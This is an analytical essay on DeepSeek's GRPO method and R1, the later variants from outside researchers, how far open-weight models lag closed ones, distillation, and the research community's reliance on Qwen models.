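The average reward is (2 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 1. The squared differences from this average are 1, 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.5, so the standard deviation is √0.5, or about 0.71. Dividing each difference by 0.71 gives the scores in the last column. Training then makes the words of answer A more likely and those of answer D less likely, within a limit on how far the model can change in one step. B and C have no effect, although B is correct and C is wrong.

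Once the model always gets the format right, only correctness affects the scores. Rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 1 produce scores of +1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for the others, as rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 would.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. The model's accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, and it started to recheck its own work.

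R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, further training on selected answers, and a second round of reinforcement learning that also covered ordinary requests. DeepSeek published R1's weights and described the rewards and many of the settings, but it did not release the training data, so R1 falls between a weights-only release and a fully open one.

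### From R1 to outside research

GRPO had been public for almost a year before R1 appeared, and its first results were modest. In *DeepSeekMath*, it raised a small model's score on the MATH benchmark from 46.8% to 51.7%. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes the method's later popularity to its efficiency and to R1's success. Releasing a strong model that anyone could test apparently did much more to popularize the method than publishing the algorithm alone.

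Other researchers soon modified the method. With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a question when its answers are all right or all wrong. If the model gets a question right in 90% of attempts, this happens in 19% of groups of 16 answers. *Reasoning Curriculum* uses a variant called DAPO, which leaves these groups out of training.

Researchers also applied GRPO beyond text-only mathematics problems. SWE-RL, described in *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), rewarded a model for how closely its software repairs matched those of human programmers. The model fixed 41.0% of the real bugs in a human-checked benchmark. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) adapts the method for models that call tools while solving mathematics problems. *Beyond KL Divergence* (2026) cites at least five other variants.

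Most of these researchers needed a smaller model than R1. Alibaba's Qwen family became the usual choice because it comes in many sizes and some of its models are already good at mathematics. DeepSeek also trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers and released them. The typical outside study therefore combines an algorithm from one Chinese company, DeepSeek, with weights from another, Alibaba. Nearly all the main experiments on transfer between kinds of reasoning problem used this combination or a similar one.

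A long list of variants shows that many people worked on the method, but not how much they improved it. A variant that raises a small model's score on a familiar benchmark by two points may not improve a large model at all, and few university groups can afford to test it on one.

### What reached the leading systems

R1 mainly helped others catch up with OpenAI, by giving them a working recipe for building a reasoning model. OpenAI already had one, o1, but had published little about how it worked. R1 did not advance the best available capability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that a closed model had reached R1's level 130 days before its release.

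Some of the later work was used in strong models. Alibaba's Qwen team developed one of the variants, group sequence policy optimization, and credited it with improving its Qwen3 models. So DeepSeek's published method led to a better one at another company, which also released models trained with it. Yin and Wang predict this kind of chain, though this one involved leading open-weight models rather than the best systems overall.

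It is much harder to tell what reached OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, because closed laboratories don't publish full training recipes for their newest models. Outsiders can't tell whether they adopted GRPO, tried it and rejected it, or never needed it. Sutskever's remark in November 2025 that value functions no longer play a prominent role fits a move toward methods like GRPO, but a company with thousands of chips could easily have discovered how to train without value functions itself, perhaps before DeepSeek did.

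Closed laboratories can use public ideas without saying so, so openness may be more useful than it looks. Their secrecy also limits how much outsiders can contribute, because outsiders may spend months solving a problem that a closed laboratory solved the year before. This was part of Chollet's complaint when the leading companies stopped publishing.

### How far open models lag

Raschka measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking an open-weight model's score on an index designed for comparisons over time and finding the first public closed model that scored at least as high. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4, 2026. No better open-weight model had appeared by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

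How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the test. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index for the first months of 2026. In October, it put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best open-weight model in cybersecurity, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of furniture assembly from photographs.

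*How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One plausible explanation is that open-weight developers train more heavily for the public tests. If so, indices built from those tests would understate the lag. Closed laboratories also have unreleased models, so the lag behind the best existing systems is longer than any of these figures.

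Open models lag the best public ones by a few months, so outsiders can study models close to the best. But many training experiments use models small enough for a few GPUs, and these smaller models are further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models able to run on consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

The lag measures how far open models are behind closed ones, so it can't show whether open releases help advance the most capable models. If outside research sped up open and closed models equally, the lag would stay at three months, as it would if outside research contributed nothing.

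How far open models lag behind closed ones may in future depend more on data than on published methods. The newsletter Interconnects describes R1 as the work of a company that switched to reasoning models unusually quickly, and Kimi K3 as the result of carrying out known steps well at large scale. Its *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead in some areas by training directly on user feedback that outsiders can't download.

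### Learning from closed models' outputs

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek openly distilled R1 into smaller models, and any developer can do something similar by collecting a closed model's answers. If open-weight developers do this on a large scale, part of their progress comes from the companies that build closed models, and the short lag between closed and open models makes open research look more capable than it would be alone.

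This is a serious objection to using the lag as evidence for open research. A developer can't copy a model's answers before that model is available, so distillation would produce models that stay a few months behind. If closed companies found a way to prevent distillation, the lag might grow, but it is unclear by how much, because developers who keep their training data private also hide how much of it came from other models.

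This objection is weaker against R1's main contribution. R1-Zero's rewards came from programs that checked its answers, and its reinforcement learning didn't train it to imitate another model's reasoning. The training method also works the same way wherever the starting model came from. However, R1-Zero started from a pretrained model whose data DeepSeek didn't publish, and reinforcement learning seems to depend heavily on what a model has already learned. Some of the ability that GRPO drew out could have come from closed models' answers in that data.

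Full openness would let users check whether a model was distilled from another. Lin and colleagues can state that their reranker learned nothing from another model because every step of its training is public. A user of an open-weight model has to rely on the developer's account. Distillation matters little to someone who only wants a cheap model for routine work, because the model's origin doesn't change how useful it is.

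### Dependence on one model family

The popularity of Qwen also makes it harder for outside researchers to tell whether their results apply to other models. Researchers often treat a result as general when several groups have reproduced it, but if those groups all started from the same weights, the result may depend on a peculiarity of those weights. Ten successful tests of a training method on Qwen2.5-Math therefore provide much less evidence that the method works generally than successful tests on ten different models would.

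The experiments with random rewards and with simple games both produced much larger gains in Qwen models than in Llama models. A researcher who had used only Qwen could have reported either result as a general discovery about reinforcement learning.

Dunivin's figures are somewhat reassuring, because nearly two thirds of the 2026 papers used more than one model family. But many of those papers only compare finished models, which takes much less computing than training each one with a new method. A second family matters most in papers that propose training methods, where adding one also takes the most computing.

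Qwen's dominance also gives Alibaba considerable influence over what outsiders can study. If Alibaba stopped releasing weights, researchers could keep using the versions they have, but these would fall further behind the frontier. Using OLMo for at least some experiments would reduce this dependence and let researchers check the training data, although results on a weaker model may not hold for the strongest ones.
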